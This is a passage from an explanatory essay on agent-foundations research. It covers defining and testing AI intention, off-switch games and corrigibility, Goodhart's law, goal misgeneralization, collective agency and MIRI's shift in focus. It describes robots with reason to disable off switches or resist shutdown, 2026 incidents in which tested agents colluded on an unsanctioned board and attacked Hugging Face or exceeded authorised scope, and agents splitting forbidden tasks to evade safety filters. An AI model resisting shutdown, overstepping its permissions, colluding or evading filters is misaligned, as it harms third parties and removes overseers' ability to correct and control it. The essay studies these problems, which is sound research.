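Whether someone intends an outcome also depends on how finely the model describes outcomes. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model treats hitting the man and killing him as separate events, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a single variable for both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which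 model is right.

Ward and colleagues found a fault in the last step of this account, which identifies the result an agent intends. It selects the best result the agent thinks possible, even if the agent can't influence whether that result happens. In their example, a video recommendation algorithm earns a reward when the user watches, and an even larger one when the user occasionally falls asleep with the app running. On the older account, the algorithm intends only this accidental outcome. Ward and colleagues instead check the outcome separately in each possible situation, and count it as intended only where the agent's choice causes it. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes it causes.

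### Testing for intention

An observer usually can't see an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with their original definition if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

They tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which they told to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". When it learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first, so by the same test it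 also intended the user to say "monkey", as a means to "banana".

Another result was harder to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing dangerous instructions, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make the item described, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text was about until he named the item. Alternatively, it may have understood all along, and the explicit mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. This is a general difficulty in testing language models, because telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed may require giving it other information as well.

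### Letting a human say no

An agent that intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose plan for fetching coffee includes getting the beans, working the machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. Not every goal-directed system has such a plan. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in an online essay that satellite navigation pursues a goal of sorts without any drive to preserve itself. But a capable agent that knows about its off switch has a reason to disable it, unless its goal gives it a reason not to.

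Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a negative result about corrigibility in agents that only maximise expected reward. In its set-up, the agent receives zero reward forever after shutdown, while another action replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice the highest reward it could otherwise receive. The agent therefore has a reason to take that action and avoid shutdown.

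*The Off-Switch Game* proposes making the agent uncertain about what its principal wants. Stuart Russell, one of its authors, illustrates the idea with Rob, a robot that can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob wants whatever is best for Alice but doesn't know whether she would like the hotel. Suppose the booking is worth +10 to her with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Rob can book the hotel immediately, switch itself off, or propose the booking and let Alice veto it, which has the same effect as switching Rob off:

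Book: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switch off: 0

Propose: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Proposing is best because Alice will veto the booking exactly when it would be bad for her. The paper proves that if the human always makes the right decision, the robot never does worse by leaving the decision to her, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even if Rob were 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, proposing it would be worth 9 and booking it only 8.

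Rob has no such reason to accept being switched off at random. If a power cut had a 40% chance of stopping Rob, it would prevent good and bad bookings alike, and the booking would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Rob should therefore guard against power cuts but not against Alice. It has reason to defer to her only if it treats her veto as evidence about what she wants.

### Humans who make mistakes

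Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the hotel is good or bad. Proposing is now worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 40%, the probability that booking without asking would be a mistake. If Rob is 95% sure Alice would like the hotel, it should ask only if she makes mistakes less than 5% of the time. With equal stakes on both sides, Rob should therefore defer to Alice when she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

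This is sometimes the right result. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But for the same reason, a robot may override an adult whose judgement it underrates. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is only partly rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch.

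A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that knows almost nothing about Alice's tastes will defer to her, but it won't know which hotel to propose. *The Off-Switch Game* finds that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that Rob might also mishear a perfectly rational Alice. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average. Proposing is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves 90% of the time and the hotel is then worth 45 on average. If Rob confuses "yes" with "no" more than about 1.2% of the time, booking is better.

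Neth also questions whether AI agents will always want to learn. The argument for deference resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes's rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it could be misleading. A realistic agent can't always update exactly, so it should allow for the chance that it will update badly. Neth notes that this can make it rational to turn down free information.

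Alice and Rob may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can have a reason to disable its switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation. Giving the human more information, or giving the robot less, can make the robot less willing to defer.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The theorems about deference also assume that the robot has an accurate model of what its principal might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can make a robot ignore human advice. In its example, a robot must choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct and advises the robot. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has a plus sign where there should be a minus,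 so it values the −50 outcome at +54. In those cases the robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because both of the values it considers possible are higher than 1.

The error and the disaster coincide in 5% of cases, for an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the robot. An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from obeying it.

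The human does better if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch. She can always advise the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This policy earns her 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can get the same reward by a route that avoids the switch, it will do so, and she again expects a loss.

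Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a properly working robot shut down instead of doing its job. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have received makes it indifferent, but then even a tiny advantage in avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so. He concludes that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on one small, verified piece of code, because programmers are unlikely to get the robot's entire model of human values right.

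### When the robot has learned enough

Rob also becomes less willing to ask as it learns. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. At first Rob is 60% sure about the hotel and asks her. After watching her choose hotels for a year, it is 97% sure about the next one, so it books without asking and would ignore her veto if it could.

This does no harm if Rob has learned her tastes correctly. But if Rob never considered her true preferences as a possibility, it can become certain of something false, like the agent that watched a fair coin and considered only biased ones. Rob would then stop respecting the off switch when Alice most needs it. A robot that foresees this may resist even earlier, reasoning that if it stays on now, it can learn what she wants and later achieve it better than she could. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that if the robot has other ways to learn about its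 objective, it might disable the switch, use those to learn, and then decide for itself.

Defenders of the approach reply that the problem is the robot's starting assumptions, not its uncertainty. With a good enough prior, the robot will learn what Alice wants and will be right to stop asking. Critics agree, but they wanted an off switch because they don't know how to write such a prior. Uncertainty about goals is most useful while the robot still has a lot to learn and the human can still teach it.

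### How aims come apart

A system can end up with aims that differ from its principal's even if everyone who built it meant well. One reason is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose Rob chooses hotels by their review scores. The true value of a hotel to Alice averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Each score equals the true value plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a normal distribution, half of any hotel's lead over the average is due to luck. The more hotels Rob considers, the higher the winning score and the more it exaggerates:

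| Hotels considered | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value of the best hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 82 |
| 1,000,000 | 119 | 84 | 99 |

These are averages. Alice still gains from a wider search, though less than the scores suggest. But if some hotels cheat, a wider search can make the result worse. Suppose one in 1,000 is filthy but buys enough fake reviews to outscore every honest hotel. If Rob considers ten hotels, it has a 1% chance of choosing a filthy one. The chance rises to 63% if it considers 1,000 and almost 100% if it considers 10,000.

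A robot trying to please Alice can correct for much of this by treating a score of 96 as evidence of a true value of about 73 and by looking out for fake reviews. A robot whose goal is the score has no reason to do either. Goodhart's law is therefore most dangerous when designers turn the measure into the system's goal.

The other reason is that a system can acquire a goal in training that its designers never gave it. Ward and colleagues discuss experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before. The reward in training had been correct, but running to the end had earned just as much as going for the coin.

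Ward and colleagues apply their test for intention to this agent. When they put the coin directly in front of it, so that it was sure to get the coin, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had a coin, which showed that it did intend to get one. More varied training fixed the problem in this game, but only because the researchers knew which two goals to separate.

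Demski and Garrabrant, in their division of embedded agency, put Goodhart's law under robust delegation and goals acquired in training under subsystem alignment. The two problems need different remedies because a better measure of what a person wants does not stop training from producing an agent that wants something else. Designers with perfect control over what an agent wants could still choose the wrong target.

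### Intentions in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' aims and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that August. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

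That is a claim about intention, and the definition suggests how to test it. Experimenters could repeat the exercise in a sealed simulation and tell the agents exactly how the scorer works. If METR is right, most of them should no longer attack. If they were attacking to get the answers, this information should change their behavior much less. On METR's account, the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car.

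The agents' motive is consistent with their being either aligned or misaligned in Christiano's sense. They may have wanted a high score regardless of what OpenAI wanted, like a robot that cares only about its review scores. Or they may have wrongly believed that investigating the scorer was part of the task. The attack would then be the same kind of mistake as buying apples for someone who prefers oranges, but with disastrous results. Telling the agents clearly that OpenAI forbids such attacks would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent trying to do what OpenAI wants should then stop.

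In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised. A model may exceed its authority because it misunderstands the limits or because it isn't trying to follow them. Clearer instructions might be enough in the first case but not in the second. OpenAI could withhold the model without knowing the cause, because users would face the consequences either way, but it would need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

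### Whose wants count

A common objection to intent alignment is that it leaves open whose wishes an AI should serve. An AI that tries to help a burglar find an empty house is aligned with the burglar. Making AI systems better at doing what their principals want could make bad principals more dangerous, and would give more power to whoever controls the most capable systems.

Christiano deliberately leaves this question out of his definition. He distinguishes getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is, and he wants a separate name for the first problem. This division is reasonable, since no choice of principal would be safe if the AI served none of them. But a developer could solve the alignment problem as he defines it and still cause a catastrophe.

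Even with a single principal, Christiano considers "what H wants" a more difficult phrase than "trying", and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. Alice may want one thing now and another once she has thought about it. Rob's proposals could also change her preferences. Neth notes that a robot might then have a reason to make her easier to please, and that an off switch wouldn't prevent this.

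With several principals, there may be nothing that they collectively want. Suppose three friends share an assistant that books their holiday. The first prefers Rome, then Paris, then Oslo. The second prefers Paris, then Oslo, then Rome. The third prefers Oslo, then Rome, then Paris. The group prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo, and Oslo to Rome, each by two votes to one. It has the same circular preferences as the traveller who kept paying to swap tickets, even though each friend's ranking is consistent.

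If the assistant has the group vote on Rome against Paris, and then on the winner against Oslo, they go to Oslo. If it starts with Paris against Oslo, and then puts the winner against Rome, they go to Rome. However hard the assistant tries to do what the group wants, it has to choose an order, and that order decides where they go.

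## Does the research follow from the premise, and is it worth doing?

Each of the three friends wanted a particular holiday, but the order of the votes decided where they went. If a similar process decides the whole future, studying what each agent wants may not reveal much about it. Kumar thought studying agents was more attractive if someone's aims will explain how the future turns out, and there are serious arguments for and against the view that they will.

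### Why someone's aims might explain the future

People have changed the planet far more than any other animal, and the usual explanation is that they can plan and reason. When enough people want a bridge across a river, one is often there a few years later. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that we underrate this power because the word "intelligence" makes us think of the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person, rather than the much larger gap between people and other animals.

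Nick Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that life from Earth will eventually form a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a world government or a dominant AI. The future would then depend largely on that body's goals.

Paul Christiano has even suggested that intelligent beings could deliberately influence the Solomonoff prior, which AIXI uses to weight programs by length. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings in one of these universes might work out that someone is using such programs to make predictions. They could then make their universe's output match the data until the user trusts it, and mislead the user after that. This is speculative, but it shows how far one can extend the argument from the power of intelligence.

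A dominant agent's goals can explain the distant future only if the agent and its successors keep those goals. In the discussion of Kumar's question, one commenter argued that superintelligent AIs would keep theirs, because evolution needs copying errors and a machine can prevent these with almost no extra resources. For example, a 256-bit checksum makes a one-gigabyte file about 0.000003% larger, and a randomly corrupted copy has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing the check. The commenter added that random changes would be useless to such an AI anyway, since it could improve itself more effectively by design.

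Another commenter objected that error correction doesn't keep goals stable when an AI's reasoning abilities change. The first commenter replied that an AI would risk its goals only for a large gain in intelligence, so there would be at most a few risky upgrades, all before it spread to other stars. But even one upgrade is a problem if the AI can't tell whether its smarter successor will keep its goals. Researchers on tiling agents study this question, and Löb's theorem is one reason it is hard. Finding out whether Kumar's premise is true therefore requires some of the research it was meant to justify.

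Perfect copying also doesn't stop selection among AIs that already differ. Suppose two designs start equally common, and one makes 1% more copies of itself in each generation. After 1,000 generations without a copying error, it outnumbers the other by about 21,000 to one.

### Why selection might explain it instead

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead that humanity's power comes less from individual cleverness than from practices that groups accumulate over generations. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Amazon spend days scraping, grating, washing and boiling it, a routine that works even if no one who follows it knows why. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but leaves enough cyanide to poison people over years, so a cook who skipped the other steps would notice nothing wrong.

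Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* collects examples of multipolar traps, situations in which each party acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. In one, 1,000 fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farm that switches its filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so it earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others have the same reason to stop, so the lake ends up polluted although no one wanted that.

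Two writers have described how such pressures could shape a future with advanced intelligence. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes an economy of software copies of human brains. Competition pushes their wages down to about the cost of running them, and most are copies of the few most productive people. Andrew Critch describes automated companies that trade mainly with each other and gradually use up the resources people need to live. If one company held back, its competitors would take over its business. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it continues whichever agents carry it out.

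The present world looks more like a competitive market than a single decision-maker. For that to last, many agents must stay roughly equal in ability while wanting different things. This means that no AI system can become far more capable than the rest, and that the long trend towards cooperation, which produced multicellular life, tribes, firms and civilisations, must have some limit. Kumar didn't think anyone had settled whether these conditions will hold.

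### Testing the inference

The research could be worth doing even if selection explains the future, because competing agents still choose, predict and copy one another. Suppose AI systems run the fish farms, and *k* of the farms use copies of one system, which all make the same choice. A CDT agent switches its filter off, because this saves it $300 and its own waste costs it only $1. An EDT or FDT agent reasons that if it switches off, its copies will too, which costs it $*k*, so it keeps its filter on whenever *k* is above 300.

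If 400 such copies filter and the other 600 farms pollute, each copy earns $1,000 − $600 − $300 = $100. If the copies also polluted, they would earn nothing. How clean the lake is therefore depends on how these agents reason about their copies, even though nobody is in charge of it.

Selection then affects which agents run the farms. The 600 polluting farms earn $400 each, four times what the copies earn, so owners may switch to the polluters' software. Once fewer than 300 copies are left, they stop filtering too. Kimi's training favoured defectors in a similar way. Predicting either result would require both decision theory and a theory of selection.

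Even if a single AI system does determine the future, the research may not follow from that premise. The system's developers will probably have trained it rather than derived it from a theory of rational choice, so experiments may reveal more about it than theorems. For example, researchers moved the coin in CoinRun and found that the trained agent had learned to run to the end of the level, which no theorem about agents would have revealed.

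Kumar's premise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the research to be worthwhile. The premise makes the aims of particular agents more important, but it doesn't determine whether theory is a good way to learn about them.

### When a group counts as someone trying

To answer Kumar's question, we must be able to tell whether anyone was trying to produce an outcome. This is difficult for a group, such as a government whose members disagree. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as an agent when treating it as one rational decision-maker successfully predicts what its members do. This applies Dennett's intentional stance to groups.

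They compare a detailed causal model, with a decision for each member of a group, to a simpler one with a single decision for the whole group. To test the simpler model, a researcher changes something in the detailed one, such as a member's preferences, and works out how everyone responds. She then makes the corresponding change in the simpler model and works out how its single agent responds. The simpler model is valid if the two results match for every change that has a counterpart in it.

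A group can pass this test even if none of its members has the group's goal. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic's only goal is to predict the reward for each action, and the actor's only goal is to get a high prediction from the critic. If action X brings a reward of 8 and Y brings 5, an accurate critic predicts this and the actor chooses X. If someone swaps the rewards, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to Y. Together they behave like one agent whose goal is to get the reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested describing the pair this way, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the description is valid.

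They also prove that a group can't be an agent if none of its members would change its own policy, whatever else changed. For example, a thousand thermostats with fixed rules can't add up to an agent. The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information the group's decision depends on, and it excludes trivial agents, such as a stone that counts as maximising utility by staying where it is.

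The farmers around the disappearing marsh are a harder case, because each of them adapts to prices. A single agent that wanted the farms to prosper would stop draining the marsh if this began to flood every farm, so an observer could ask whether the farmers would stop too.

Jørgensen and colleagues measured how well a country can be treated as one agent in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each citizen benefits from her own country's pollution up to a point, and suffers from the world total. Her utility is

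*a* × *q* − *b* × *q*² − *d* × *Q*²

where *q* is her country's pollution, *Q* is the world's, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. The researchers lowered *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the pollution levels that would result if every citizen voted in her own interest. They then trained a model with only five agents, one for each country, to predict those levels.

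| How each country decides | Error of the five-agent model | Error if one predicts no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism chooses the level with the highest total utility for a country's citizens. It charges each citizen for any loss her vote causes the others, so she has no reason to misreport her preferences. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility, so the country behaves like one large citizen. When a randomly drawn citizen decides instead, the five-agent model does worse than predicting no change, though part of the error presumably comes from the draw, which no model can predict. In this simulation, which is only a proof of concept, the voting rule determines whether a country acts like an agent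 with a goal.

Other accounts of group agency don't depend on prediction. Many philosophers require a group's members to share an intention. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) instead bases group agency on the social ties within a group, and allows a group to pursue a goal it isn't collectively aware of.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that advanced AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with goals distinct from those of their members. People might design these group agents, or markets for AI services might produce them. In the second case, selection would have created an agent that might then determine what happened next. The roughly 700 AI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face may have formed a group agent. By the definition in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, that depends on whether a single goal would predict how they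 responded as a group when circumstances changed.

### Whether there is a precise theory to find

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised a view he called "realism about rationality", which treats intelligence as something like momentum, a quantity physicists can define with an equation and prove things about. Ngo thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness. Biologists need this concept, but they have no simple formula for an organism's fitness because it depends on the organism's whole body, genes and environment. Realists find it natural to think there is one ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are always bad. Ngo was sceptical of such ideas because human minds and neural networks are so messy.

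Abram Demski replied that he could accept the comparison with fitness, because biologists had good reason to want a theory of evolution however messy fitness turned out to be. Ngo answered that the theory of evolution doesn't come from studying perfectly fit organisms, an idea that may not make sense, and that the same could be true of perfectly rational agents. Demski thought this misdescribed the research. Logical induction, for example, is about how a reasoner with limited computing power improves.

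Another researcher in the discussion asked whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough for others to build on. Engineers can build a search engine out of logic gates, through many intermediate layers, because each layer does almost exactly what the theory predicts. The theory of evolution supports shorter inferences, such as the warning that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective. If the theory of agents is like the theory of evolution, it may give useful warnings about AI but won't let anyone design a safe system from first principles. Some of its results are very precise, such as the limit on errors in a world model extracted from an agent, but they rest on assumptions that real AI systems may not meet.

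A related criticism is that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that exists independently of our purposes. On this view, "agent" is a convenient label, like "weed", for systems that combine features such as self-modelling and information processing in different ways. The danger is that researchers will assume that every agent is an imperfect utility maximiser and will become a better one as it grows more capable.

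The critic who makes this argument accepts that a false picture can be useful. The physicist Leo Szilard is said to have told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule trying to kick them. Uranium behaves the same however people describe it, but an AI system trained on text that describes AIs as ruthless maximisers might behave like one.

Defenders reply that a concept can be useful without sharp boundaries, and that many theories of agency don't assume utility maximisation. They also point out that companies can make money from AI systems that pursue goals, such as one that runs a business. So someone will probably build such systems, whether or not "agent" is a natural kind.

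Ngo has since moved close to the view he criticised, and now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical alignment work, and vice versa. If he is right, there is little reason to choose between Kumar's two lists of fields, since each would contribute to the other.

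### MIRI's change of course

Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Scott Garrabrant and Demski all worked on these problems at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which no longer has a team for them. Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would lead to better morals. He came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment.

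MIRI says it made research on the foundations of agency a main focus in 2013, then prioritised a more engineering-heavy programme instead from 2017 to 2020. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the later programme had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public communication first, seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated the organisation's call to shut down frontier AI development. It also announced that MIRI's Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced they had grown more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time.

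Their stated reason is about how fast the research can progress, not whether its questions matter. One commenter pointed out that a pause in AI development is useful only if researchers do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't support work that needs that time. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in this particular research to keep funding it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. Soares and Yudkowsky also believe that people should enhance human intelligence first, then leave alignment to those smarter people.

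One member of staff disagreed with the organisation's new priorities, arguing that its greatest strength was research and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. MIRI (2024) said at the end of that year that it still supported some alignment research, but expected an extinction-level catastrophe unless governments suspended frontier AI research. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, said the team had been well worth funding because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

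### Neither mathematics nor science

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) tries to explain why outsiders find the field hard to understand. Unlike mathematicians, who can study any axioms they like, agent foundations researchers want to understand something in the real world. But they can't observe it as scientists usually can, because the powerful agents that concern them don't exist yet, and building one to find out how it behaves could be fatal. Altair spends his time reading mathematics and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and finds it hard to think of an experiment that would help. He thinks people already have enough information about agents but don't understand it.

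Altair compares the field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair thought Turing wanted to help people build better computers, but readers pointed out that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. The example still shows that a theory can come before the machines it describes.

Altair also mentions the nuclear physicists who got the first chain reactions mostly right at the first attempt. This comparison is weaker, because Enrico Fermi's team built about thirty smaller experimental piles of uranium before the one that sustained a chain reaction.

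An anonymous critic of the essay argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, many similar-looking models don't, and they can only be told apart by observation. The critic added that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Humans and current AI models are both available for study, and the critic argued that a theory that doesn't apply to either may not apply to the first dangerous AI. The critic also quoted Soares himself, who expects early AI minds to be a tangle of improvised parts with no clearly separate goal.

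A defender answered that many basic scientific ideas, including Einstein's relativity and Schrödinger's prediction about the structure of genetic material, began with reasoning rather than new experiments. The critic replied that scientists kept these ideas because later experiments supported them. Altair doesn't really dispute this. He said he hadn't meant to rule out all contact with reality. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but doesn't have one yet after more than three years of work.

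Other agency researchers already test their ideas on AI systems, as Ward and colleagues did with their definition of intention. Cole Wyeth, who worked on reflective oracles, predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from the Solomonoff prior without extra training. He reports that they apparently are, though he calls the evidence very loose. The critic's objection therefore applies only to purely theoretical work on agency.

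The main defence of the theoretical work is that nobody can trust a claim about AI safety if its central terms are unclear. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) says he thinks confusion about concepts such as human values is the bottleneck in AI safety. If a company reports that its model never intends to cause harm, the report could be true on Ward and colleagues' definition even if the model knowingly causes terrible side effects. Readers therefore need to know what the company means by "intends" before the report can reassure them.

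This is a good reason to work on concepts, but not to skip experiments. For example, Ward and colleagues' trial with GPT-4 revealed a difficulty in testing for intention that their definition alone had not.

### Who does this work in 2026

When he left MIRI, Demski planned to continue his research on tiling agents and asked the public to help fund it. He wants to know when an AI that can modify itself will keep its safety-relevant properties, and when people can justifiably trust an AI. He also planned to work more openly, because he found that secrecy had deprived the research of useful feedback. Altair's research group, Dovetail, uses mathematics to study the nature of AI agents. MIRI now focuses on public outreach. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduces AI StopWatch, a running commentary on AI news that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as the risk of extinction.

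The Cooperative AI Foundation, where a co-author of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* works, is offering money for research on groups of agents. In *The Science of Agent Networks*, the foundation asks for definitions of collective agency that researchers can use in realistic settings. It warns that several existing proposals, including the one by Jørgensen and colleagues, either need an impractical number of observations and interventions or rely on simplified models that are hard to construct. The foundation also wants tests of whether individually safe AI agents become dangerous together, for example by jointly resisting shutdown or by splitting a forbidden task into parts that each agent's safety filter would allow.
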